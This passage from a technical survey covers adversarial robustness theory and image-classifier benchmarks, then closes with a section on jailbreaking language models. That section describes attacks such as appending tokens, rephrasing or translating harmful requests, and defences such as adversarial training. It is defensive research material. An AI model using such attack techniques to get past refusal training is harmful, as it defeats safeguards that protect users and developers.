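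The general form of sanitization also allows the repaired classifier to differ from f on a share of inputs that depends on the bound on the boundary volume. Closer agreement with f requires a limit on r and extra assumptions about the shape of the boundary. In the learning algorithm, ε and r are set separately, so a user can request higher accuracy at the same radius, but the algorithm then takes longer to run.

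With Gaussian inputs, a user can also use the learning algorithm to replace a suspicious classifier. The user generates random inputs, labels them with the old classifier, and trains a new one on these labeled inputs. The new classifier has a boundary volume of O(K·r) whether or not the old one was robust. It agrees with the old one on most inputs only if some classifier in the target class also does.

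## How large a model must be to fit data robustly

Lange and colleagues' algorithm is slow because a high-degree polynomial has a huge number of coefficients to fit. Training a neural network similarly involves fitting its parameters, or weights. A robust network may need far more parameters than an accurate one, in addition to more examples and a harder search. For a fully connected network, the computation in one pass over the training data is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, and adversarial training multiplies it by the number of attack steps.

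### The law of robustness

Suppose a model gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts the label from the sign of the score. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · ‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z

An adversary that moves an input by a distance r can change the score by at most L·r. If the score is 0.8 and L is 2, no move shorter than 0.4 can flip the prediction. At L = 50, the guarantee covers only moves shorter than 0.016.

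In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on L that they called a universal law of robustness. It concerns n training examples with d coordinates, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1, and labels between −1 and 1. The law rests on three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. The input does not fully determine the label, and the remaining variance has an average σ² above zero.
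- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
- The model has p parameters of limited size, and a small change in the parameters changes its output only slightly.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, states the result as follows. If the model's average squared error on the training set is at least ε below σ², then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

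L ≥ ε · √(nd/p)

An error below σ² means the model has fitted the noise in individual labels, as large networks do when they reach zero training error. About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels. Fitting them while keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters, so a smooth fit requires a model about d times as large.

### Why a smooth fit takes so many parameters

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the input. Then σ² is 1, and a training error of 1 − ε requires the average of y·f(x) over the training set to be at least ε/2.

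1. Take one function f, fixed before anybody draws the data. By isoperimetry, f(x) is within about L/√d of a constant for nearly every input. With 3,072 coordinates and L = 1, that is 0.018.
2. The constant part contributes almost nothing to the average of y·f(x), because the coin tosses cancel. The rest consists of n terms of size about L/√d with random signs, so its average is about L/√(nd). The chance that it reaches ε/2 is roughly e^(−ε²nd/(8L²)).
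3. Now count the functions in the model. If we round each parameter to one of k values, there are kᵖ functions, and every other setting of the parameters gives nearly the same output as one of them.
4. Some function can fit the labels only if kᵖ is large enough to make up for the tiny chance in step 2. This requires p·ln k ≥ ε²nd/(8L²), which rearranges to L ≥ ε·√(nd/(8p·ln k)).

A smooth function is nearly constant on high-dimensional data, so it can fit random labels only by chance. A model must therefore be able to represent a great many functions before one of them is likely to fit.

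### The numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Without ε, constants and logarithms, the law gives L ≥ 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, L ≥ 3.9 for one with 10 million, and L ≥ 1 for one with about 154 million.

These figures are much less reliable than they look. Peter's version of the law has explicit constants, which divide the bound by 512 and multiply p by a logarithm of at least 3.9. For a network with as many parameters as images (p = n), the resulting lower bound on L is less than 0.06. With p = n, the bound can exceed 1 only if d is above about a million.

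The law also depends on label noise, because ε cannot exceed σ². If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, σ² would be about 0.04, and the bound would fall from 55 to 2.2.

The largest uncertainty is the dimension. Isoperimetry depends on the number of directions in which photographs actually vary, which is smaller than the number of pixel values. For MNIST, *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that about 10 numbers can describe an image of 784 pixels. With 60,000 training images, this lower dimension reduces nd from 47 million to 600,000. A similar reduction for CIFAR-10 would put the threshold well below the size of ordinary networks.

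### Other assumptions about the data

Without isoperimetry, the factor d disappears. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of order ε·√(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region, up to logarithmic factors. At p = n this is ε, so it does not imply that a smooth fit takes more parameters than an ordinary one. They also proved a bound of order ε·n^(1/d) that does not depend on the model. It holds because n points in a bounded region cannot all be far apart, and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this bound is almost uninformative for images.

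Peter studied an intermediate case, inputs with heavier tails than Gaussian ones, such as those whose coordinates independently follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. The original bound still holds when p times its logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger models, the guaranteed L falls in proportion to n√d/p, so the law requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit. For CIFAR-10, that would be 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also constructed a Laplace example in which very large models reach the weaker bound, up to a constant factor, so a better proof could not restore the original law in general.

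Bubeck and Sellke's law does not cover networks with extremely large weights. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that, for two-layer networks and Gaussian data, the law holds for weights of any size. According to Peter, Shmalo proved the conjecture in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for all continuous piecewise linear activation functions.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli showed in 2023 that "random features" models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, remain fragile at every size by their measure of sensitivity. But some models that approximate fully trained networks reach the law's limit once p is about nd.

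### A smooth fit can be useless on new data

A small Lipschitz constant and a perfect fit to the training set do not guarantee a low robust error. For example, n random points of length about 1 in many dimensions typically lie about 1.4 apart. Suppose a function has a cone-shaped bump around each point, with height equal to the point's label and a radius of 0.67. The bumps do not overlap, so the function fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, and keeps its sign when an adversary moves a training point by less than 0.67.

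A new input almost always falls outside all the bumps, where the function is zero and so predicts nothing. The model needs about nd parameters to store the centres of the bumps, which matches the number in Bubeck and Sellke's law. The law is therefore close to the best possible, but a model that meets it may only have memorized its training set.

Conversely, a classifier with a large Lipschitz constant can be robust. The constant is the steepest slope anywhere, including where inputs almost never occur. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 but leaves every prediction unchanged.

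### From a smooth fit to robust error

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robust generalization a "fantastic" open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approach it through the squared error under attack, the largest value of (f(z) − y)² for z within a distance ρ of the input. If a model has an average squared error of R on the unaltered training examples, an adversary can raise it to at most

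(√R + L·ρ)²

On new data, the error under attack is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise. Suppose σ² is 0.25, R is 0.04, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1. The training error under attack is then at most 0.09, while the error on new data is at least 0.25. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore always has a lower error under attack on its training data than on new data.

A class of functions can have such a gap only if it is rich enough to match random patterns in the training set, and for smooth functions this limits how small L can be. When More and colleagues apply the argument to all functions with Lipschitz constant L, they get the same n^(1/d) as Wu and colleagues. They then restrict it to functions whose error under attack is small on average. Up to constants that depend on d, the bound becomes

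L ≥ Δ / (ρσ + D·n^(−1/d) + ρ√Δ), with Δ = ε − n^(−1/d) − √(r/n)

where D is the diameter of the input region and r limits the average square of the loss under attack. For ρ = 0, this grows with n^(1/d) as before. For any fixed ρ above zero it levels off, because a steep function already has a large training error under attack and there is no longer a gap to explain.

The bound is informative only if Δ is positive. Ignoring constants, this requires more than (1/ε)^d examples, or about 10⁹²⁵ for ε = ½ and the dimension of CIFAR-10. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, and More and colleagues note that it enters only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. They did not test these results on trained models. Their work connects the two kinds of robustness in one direction, since it shows that fitting noise creates a gap, but not that a larger model would have a low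 robust error.

### A version for classifiers

A classifier that outputs only labels jumps from one value to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. Under isoperimetry, this distance is close to its average for most inputs because it has Lipschitz constant 1 as a function of the input, so few inputs lie right at the boundary. With 3,072 coordinates and S = 0.1, at most about 2% of inputs lie within 0.05 of the boundary.

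Their law covers a finite class of N classifiers, with p = ln N. This includes any network on a computer, where a parameter with 32 bits adds about 22 to p. It assumes that even the best classifier in the class has an error of at least ε on new data, for example because of label noise. It also requires p to be at least n, and some regularity of the input space and the boundary. If a classifier's training error is at least ε below that of the best classifier on new data, then with high probability S is at most of order

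√(p/(nd)) / ε

or of order 1/√d, whichever is larger. When p is about n, an adversary therefore has to move the average CIFAR-10 image by only about 2% of its length, ignoring constants. A stability of order 1 again requires p to be about nd. The theorem covers networks whose units are step functions, and von Berg and colleagues consider it well suited to transformers, the networks behind current language models, whose attention layers generally have no finite Lipschitz constant.

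The argument fails for infinite classes because a tiny change in a parameter can reverse every label. For example, the sign of w·tanh(x) flips almost everywhere when w goes from slightly above zero to slightly below. Von Berg and colleagues therefore measure the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio is at most S and follows a similar law.

To test the theory, they trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They estimated the stability S by increasing the size of an attack until the prediction changed. As width increased, stability and test accuracy rose together and then levelled off, while the size of the weights did not track test accuracy. Networks of step-function units on MNIST behaved similarly.

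These experiments show that wider networks tend to be more stable, but they do not establish a threshold at nd. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary. The trend also depends on the data. In a test with Gaussian inputs of small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off. When the variance was larger, and the inputs therefore less concentrated, the widest networks were less stable than narrower ones.

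### Tasks that need exponentially large networks

Li and colleagues asked how large a network must be to have a low robust error on new data. They assume no label noise and require only that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues observed in 2020 that the classes in real image datasets are usually much farther apart than the perturbations that researchers study. With such separation, a classifier that compares an input's distances to the two classes is robust, so Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness is not inherently hard. Li and colleagues replied that a network of reasonable size may be unable to represent this classifier.

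A moderately sized network is enough to fit the training set robustly. A ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can provably classify n well-separated d-dimensional examples with no robust errors if the adversary moves inputs by less than ε/2. Some training sets require at least on the order of √(nd) parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million and √(nd) is about 12,000. Schmidt and colleagues' network already fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under attack, so capacity to fit the training set is not the current bottleneck on that dataset.

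Classifying new data robustly can require a far larger model. In Li and colleagues' hard task, as in Prach and Lampert's later one, an arbitrary function φ sets the label and one coordinate reveals it. Li and colleagues' φ labels the points of a (d − 1)-dimensional grid with K = ⌊1/(2ε)⌋ values per side, and the last coordinate is slightly above or below ½ depending on the label. An efficient algorithm can learn the flat boundary at ½ from a number of examples proportional to d.

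The last coordinate is useless under attack, so a robust network has to reproduce φ. There are K^(d−1) grid points and 2 to that power possible functions φ. Suppose networks with M parameters could reach 90% robust accuracy for every φ. One larger network with about M³ parameters can imitate all of them, and a counting argument shows that its VC dimension must be at least 0.05·K^(d−1). But the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its number of parameters, so M⁶ must be at least of order K^(d−1), and

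M ≥ K^((d−1)/6)

up to constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.1, this is about 1,000 parameters for d = 27, 3 × 10¹¹ for d = 100 and 10³⁵⁸ for the 3,072 coordinates of CIFAR-10. The result holds however small the perturbations are, and for any type of model whose VC dimension grows no faster than a power of its number of parameters. Combining smaller models in a vote adds capacity, but does not avoid the bound if the vote as a whole is such a model.

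Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new images because networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are weak. This conjecture is open to the same doubt as Prach and Lampert's exponential gap, because the robust features of photographs are probably more regular than an arbitrary φ. A human brain classifies photographs robustly with perhaps 10¹⁵ connections, far fewer than 10³⁵⁸.

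A smaller difference in complexity could still matter. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that when a robust fit is much harder to represent than an ordinary one, a network that minimizes ordinary training error will learn simple features instead of robust ones. This explains why ordinary training produces fragile networks, but adversarial training penalizes those simple features.

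### Data with fewer effective dimensions

The exponential bound shrinks if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface within the d-dimensional space, where k is much smaller than d. For a broad family of such surfaces, Li and colleagues proved that a network can avoid all robust errors with a number of parameters exponential in about k·log d instead of d. They also proved a lower bound that is still exponential in k.

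However, this upper bound applies only to an adversary that must keep its altered inputs on the surface. For photographs, such an adversary would have to replace one realistic picture with another. Standard attacks change pixels independently and usually produce images that no camera would record, so the theorem gives no upper bound on the network size needed to resist them.

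## Measurements on image classifiers

To find out whether data, computing or model size limits the robustness of real networks, researchers vary one at a time and measure robust accuracy on new images. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

### Current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. On CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. An ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. The 2018 network by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack.

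As of April 2026, the best leaderboard entry had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a standard accuracy of 93.68% (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). A network outside the leaderboard reached a robust accuracy of 74.97% under the same attack, with a standard accuracy of 95.76% (Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

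ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, and the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a standard accuracy of 78.80%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It uses MeanSparse, which is added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the same method scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%, so the ImageNet robust accuracy may also be somewhat too high.

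Many robust accuracies published before AutoAttack were too high. Its developers, Croce and Hein, ran it on 49 defences in 2020. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The network of Carmon and colleagues, which had scored 62.5% under gradient attacks, scores 59.53% on RobustBench. Weak attacks made some defences look more robust than they were, but they cannot explain why robust accuracy is low, since better attacks only lower it further.

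Robust training also reduces standard accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where figures for exactly the same architecture were available, the robust models' standard accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The CIFAR figures are for changes of up to 8/255.

### Certified robust accuracy

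An attack can miss errors, so Prach and Lampert measured robustness with a guarantee instead. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose list of class scores moves by at most r when the input moves by a distance r. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·r, which happens when one score rises by r/√2 and the other falls by the same amount. An adversary with reach ε therefore cannot change a correct prediction if

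score of the correct class − highest other score > √2·ε

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image that fails may still be safe. At the usual limit of ε = 36/255, the correct class must lead by 0.2. The check needs only one run of the network per image.

This limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. An adversary that can change every colour value by 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image about 12 times as far, so the certified and AutoAttack figures at these limits are not comparable.

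### More images or more computing

Schmidt and colleagues found in 2018 that robust accuracy rises with more training images. Prach and Lampert later trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, doubling the number of passes over the images whenever they halved the number of images. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Longer training cannot explain this gain, because the total amount of computation was the same for every subset.

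When they kept the same images and only trained for longer, the networks also improved, but by much less, and the curves flattened.

MNIST and CIFAR-100 gave similar results, and the three datasets suggest an S-shaped curve. With very few images, accuracy is no better than guessing. It then rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of images doubles, and flattens as it approaches 100%. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy is about 62%. If it kept rising at the same rate, reaching 95% would take between six and seven more doublings, or about 5 million images, and the flattening would increase that number.

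The experiments also compared convolutional and plain fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge or an eye looks like in each position. This is a large advantage in ordinary image classification, but here the fully connected network had almost the same certified accuracy after long training. A design that reduces the data needed for accuracy therefore does not necessarily reduce the data needed for robustness.

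One possible reason for the constant gain per doubling is that adding training images fills the space of possible images very slowly. If the data effectively have k dimensions, the distance from a new image to its nearest training image shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k). Prach and Lampert estimated k at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the training set brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer. They calculated that it would take 10³¹ images to bring a typical nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1. Their guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule is therefore useless in practice, but neural networks need far fewer images than that rule.

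### Directions with little variance

Prach and Lampert looked in CIFAR-10 for a counterpart to the tiny coordinate in their theoretical task. They computed the dataset's principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then removed some of these directions from the images and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what remained. The table gives results on test images.

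| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 directions contain only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these directions classifies 85% of test images correctly. A robust network cannot use them, because the adversary can cancel such small differences. Images vary a great deal along the first 16 directions, but these are of little use for classifying new images. In the last row, which combines the two sets, ordinary learning still works well but robust learning mostly fails, as in the theoretical task.

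These fragile directions explain only part of the difference between standard and robust accuracy on the full images. Removing them lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 3 points, to 91%, while certified accuracy stays near 61%. A gap of 30 points therefore remains when only the 512 directions with the most variance are kept. Those directions may contain other fragile cues, such as faint textures, which this method cannot separate from robust ones.

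### Robust overfitting

A network that does well under attack on its training images can still do badly on new ones. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes over the training images, without the standard random crops and flips. A fully connected network became almost perfectly robust on the training set, even to changes of length 1, about seven times the usual limit. These networks are therefore large enough to fit the current training set robustly, though the theoretical lower bounds on model size could still matter for larger training sets. On test images, the fully connected network did much worse at every size of change.

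The special layers of 1-Lipschitz networks do not prevent high standard accuracy. Prach and Lampert built one such network whose results depended on a single setting in the loss function. One value of the setting gave 93.2% standard accuracy but zero certified robust accuracy, while another gave 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. No value gave good results on both.

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can peak and then fall while the network continues to improve on its training images. Developers often respond with early stopping, which means testing the network regularly on images held out from training and keeping the version that did best. Wu, Song and colleagues set their record without early stopping. They trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 million computer-generated images, and kept the final network.

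### Generated training images

Most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Developers use them to produce millions of images that resemble those in CIFAR-10, then add these to the adversarial training data. The table shows results for the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, as listed by RobustBench.

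| Training images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 57.14% |
| With extra real images (2020) | 65.87% |
| With 1 million generated images (2021) | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated images (2021) | 66.10% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 70.69% |

The last two rows suggest that image quality can matter more than quantity, but other training settings also changed between these entries. Wu, Song and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training the same network for the same number of passes and varying only the share of generated images. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images alone, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with generated images alone. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step gradient attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

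Training time was the same, so the 17-point gain came from the images and not from extra computation on the classifier. The network's standard accuracy also rose by about 17 points, from 77.16% to 94.40%. Adversarial training on too few different images had therefore lowered standard accuracy as well as robustness.

The generator in this experiment was trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, so its pictures contain no information about the ten classes beyond what was in the original 50,000 images, apart from general assumptions in the generator's design. The original images were therefore enough for a robust accuracy of more than 70%, but direct adversarial training on them reached only 57%. This is strong evidence that standard adversarial training wastes data, though it does not show how much further a better method could get with the same images.

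Some results with generated images depend on outside data. The best certified robust accuracy that Prach and Lampert cite, 78.1%, came from a team that added a million generated images and selected them with a model trained on 940 million other images. When Prach and Lampert trained their own 1-Lipschitz networks on up to a million generated images, accuracy kept rising with more images, but the gains shrank because the networks stayed the same size.

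### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on model size and on the number and quality of training images. They did 238 training runs, using networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better, and zero means that the statistics match. Their seven image sets had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

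For a network with N parameters, D training images and an FID of F, their main formula is

loss = A/N^α + B·(1 + F)^ζ / D^β + E·(1 + F)^η

where the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements. The loss combines mistakes on unaltered images with changes in the prediction under attack. A larger model reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. The third term is a floor that remains however large the model and the dataset become. Poor images increase the second term and also raise the floor.

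Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to runs on four of the image sets, and it accurately predicted the results on two others. It did not fit the set with the worst images, so they also tried a more complicated formula, which fitted all seven sets. For perfect images, the two formulas give loss floors of 0.48 and 0.52. After converting loss to accuracy, the team predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing.

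A forward pass is one run of a network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and an adversarial step with a ten-step attack takes about as much as 27. The attack accounts for 21 of the 27, and comparing the predictions for the original and altered images and updating the weights account for the other six.

The formula implies an optimal way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. With high-quality images, both should grow roughly as the square root of compute. Earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59% using the same compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. The run that reached 73.71% used a larger network, 500 million training samples and more than 10²¹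 arithmetic operations.

Training a classifier to human-level robustness, which the team put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This is several hundred million times the computation used in the record run. If the best balance between model size and data stayed the same, the network would have trillions of parameters and train on roughly 20 trillion images.

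This estimate extends a curve almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. It also assumes perfect generated images, which are not available, and a single family of networks. Wu, Song and colleagues reached their higher score with a different design, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The 10³⁰ figure is therefore a forecast for one method, not a lower bound on the computation that robust learning requires. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on better algorithms and architectures.

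More computation still improves robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues started from a transformer with a robust accuracy of 71.31%. A larger version reached 72.17%, and training the original for three times as long gave 72.52%. A larger network trained for five times as long reached 74.97%. All the runs used generated images from the same source, so the total gain of 3.7 points came from model size and training time.

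### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A robust accuracy of 100% may be impossible on CIFAR-10, however well a classifier learns. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and a change of 8/255 in every colour value can alter what they show. The benchmark uses the original-label version of robust error, so it counts a classifier's answer as an error even when the answer correctly describes the altered image.

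To see how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images and rated their confidence. The three people then classified the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images.

The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognizable object of another kind. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to identify.

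| | All test images | Without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, on average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors under attack. Without them, the network is still 17 points behind people, so this flaw in the benchmark explains a substantial part of the gap but not most of it.

The figures for people are rough because they depend on the assumption that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and because three researchers from the same team are a very small sample. The attacks were also aimed at the network, not at human vision. The close match between the 90.46% for people and the predicted plateau near 90% could therefore be partly a coincidence.

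The number of invalid images can also change as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. An attack on a robust network may have to change what the picture shows, because the faint noise that can fool a fragile network may not be enough. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the label.

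### Large pretrained models

Many vision models now learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data makes such models robust. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models on altered images, which included shifts in colour and brightness, semi-transparent geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects. For each model, they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images classified correctly before the alteration that the model gets wrong afterward.

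Having ten times as many training images was associated with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and having ten times as many parameters was associated with a success rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models are usually also trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects together, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to about 0.5 points, while the effect of ten times as many parameters was still 12.5 points.

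The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the quantity. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and only 10.3% of the attacks on it succeeded. Two SigLIP models were nearly as robust, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models, which are trained on captioned web images, were less robust than the size of their datasets would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the web data were of lower quality. Within a given CLIP design, however, training on more images almost always made the model more robust.

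The evidence on training methods is less clear. On average, attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time against models trained on human labels, and about 28% of the time against models trained on unlabelled images or captions. These averages do not correct for differences in model size, and Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the training method has a limited effect. Attacks succeeded only 16.8% of the time against one supervised model, SwinV2-L, which was trained on 14 million images.

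Training on a specific type of alteration greatly improved accuracy on that type. After the team trained ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, on images covered with geometric patterns, its accuracy on such images was close to that of six human participants, who were right more than 93% of the time at every pattern strength. The network also handled patterns with new shapes and sizes, but not new colours.

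These results are weak evidence about the worst-case robustness that the theorems describe, because the alterations were fixed in advance or random, not optimized against each model. An ordinary network can handle many of them and still fail on every image under AutoAttack. At least on CIFAR-10, additional images help adversarial training on small perturbations far more than they helped these models.

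### Methods that might use data better

Several results suggest that existing methods are inefficient. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to the architecture and training procedure also significantly affected robustness on ImageNet. The most important change was replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard used no additional training data, so most of the differences between them come from design and training.

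Theory suggests another possible improvement, which is to have several adversarially trained networks vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri proposed testing this. RobustBench lists a few combinations of networks, but all predate the proposal and most had a different purpose. For example, MixedNUTS (2024) combines an ordinary network with a robust one to recover standard accuracy. It reaches 95.19% accuracy on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for a single network trained on 50 million generated images.

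A direct test would be to train several networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compare their majority vote with one network that used the same total compute. The attack would have to target all the voters together. Because a majority vote changes abruptly, its gradient doesn't help an attacker, and a gradient attack that ignored this would make the vote look more robust than it is.

The gain from voting could be small, because adversarial examples for one network often fool others trained on similar data. If an attack already fools most of the networks, adding more will not correct the error.

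## Language models and adversarial prompts

A language model continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. In adversarial training, developers train the model to refuse the jailbreaks that succeeded against it. But several assumptions in the theory of robust classifiers don't hold for prompts.

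### What changes when the input is a prompt

Image researchers mostly use the same perturbation set, all pixel changes of up to ε. Prompts have no such standard set. An attacker can append text, rephrase a request or translate it, and none of these changes is small by any common measure. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) points out that the goal also differs, since a chat model should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt.

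Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a token in small steps the way the attack of Mądry and colleagues changes each pixel. Appending 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts, so searching them is slow.

A language model's output is open-ended, so researchers need a way to judge whether an answer is harmful. They usually use another language model, which makes mistakes. The model under attack learned when to refuse from a limited number of examples, so an attack can succeed simply because the model never learned to refuse that kind of request.

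### Which theorems still apply

The theory applies to a classifier that labels prompts harmful or harmless before they reach the language model. Suppose the developer fixes a list of 250 ways to translate or paraphrase a prompt without changing its correct label. The perturbation set is the prompt and its 250 rewrites, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's distribution-free guarantee applies however long the list is. The developer can also find every robust error on the training set by running the classifier on each training prompt and all its rewrites.

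The guarantee covers only the listed rewrites, and only prompts from the same distribution as the training data. Attackers can violate both conditions.

A developer who cannot list every way to rewrite a prompt may still have a program that finds successful rewrites. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that does not know the perturbation set but can call a perfect attack, which finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists. They prove that such a learner can succeed exactly when the class of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when the learner labels inputs one at a time and is told the right answer after each guess.

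Finite VC dimension no longer guarantees a finite number of mistakes. Threshold classifiers on a line have VC dimension 1, but an opponent can always ask about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold may still lie and declare the guess wrong, so the number of mistakes has no limit. A computer can represent only a finite number N of classifiers, so their Littlestone dimension is at most log₂ N. For a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, this bound is 112 billion, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

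Real attacks are also imperfect. If an imperfect attack does not change over time, Montasser and colleagues guarantee low error against that same attack. If the attacker adapts, their learner updates after every successful attack, and they bound the total number of successes. Updating requires the developer to notice each successful attack and find out the correct label.

Results about Gaussian classes, margins, boundary volume and Lipschitz constants do not carry over directly to text prompts, because they depend on how far an adversary moves an input. They can apply only to the numbers that a model computes from the text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, some contrived language models have harmful prompts that no computationally efficient filter can recognize.

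### Training on short additions to resist long ones

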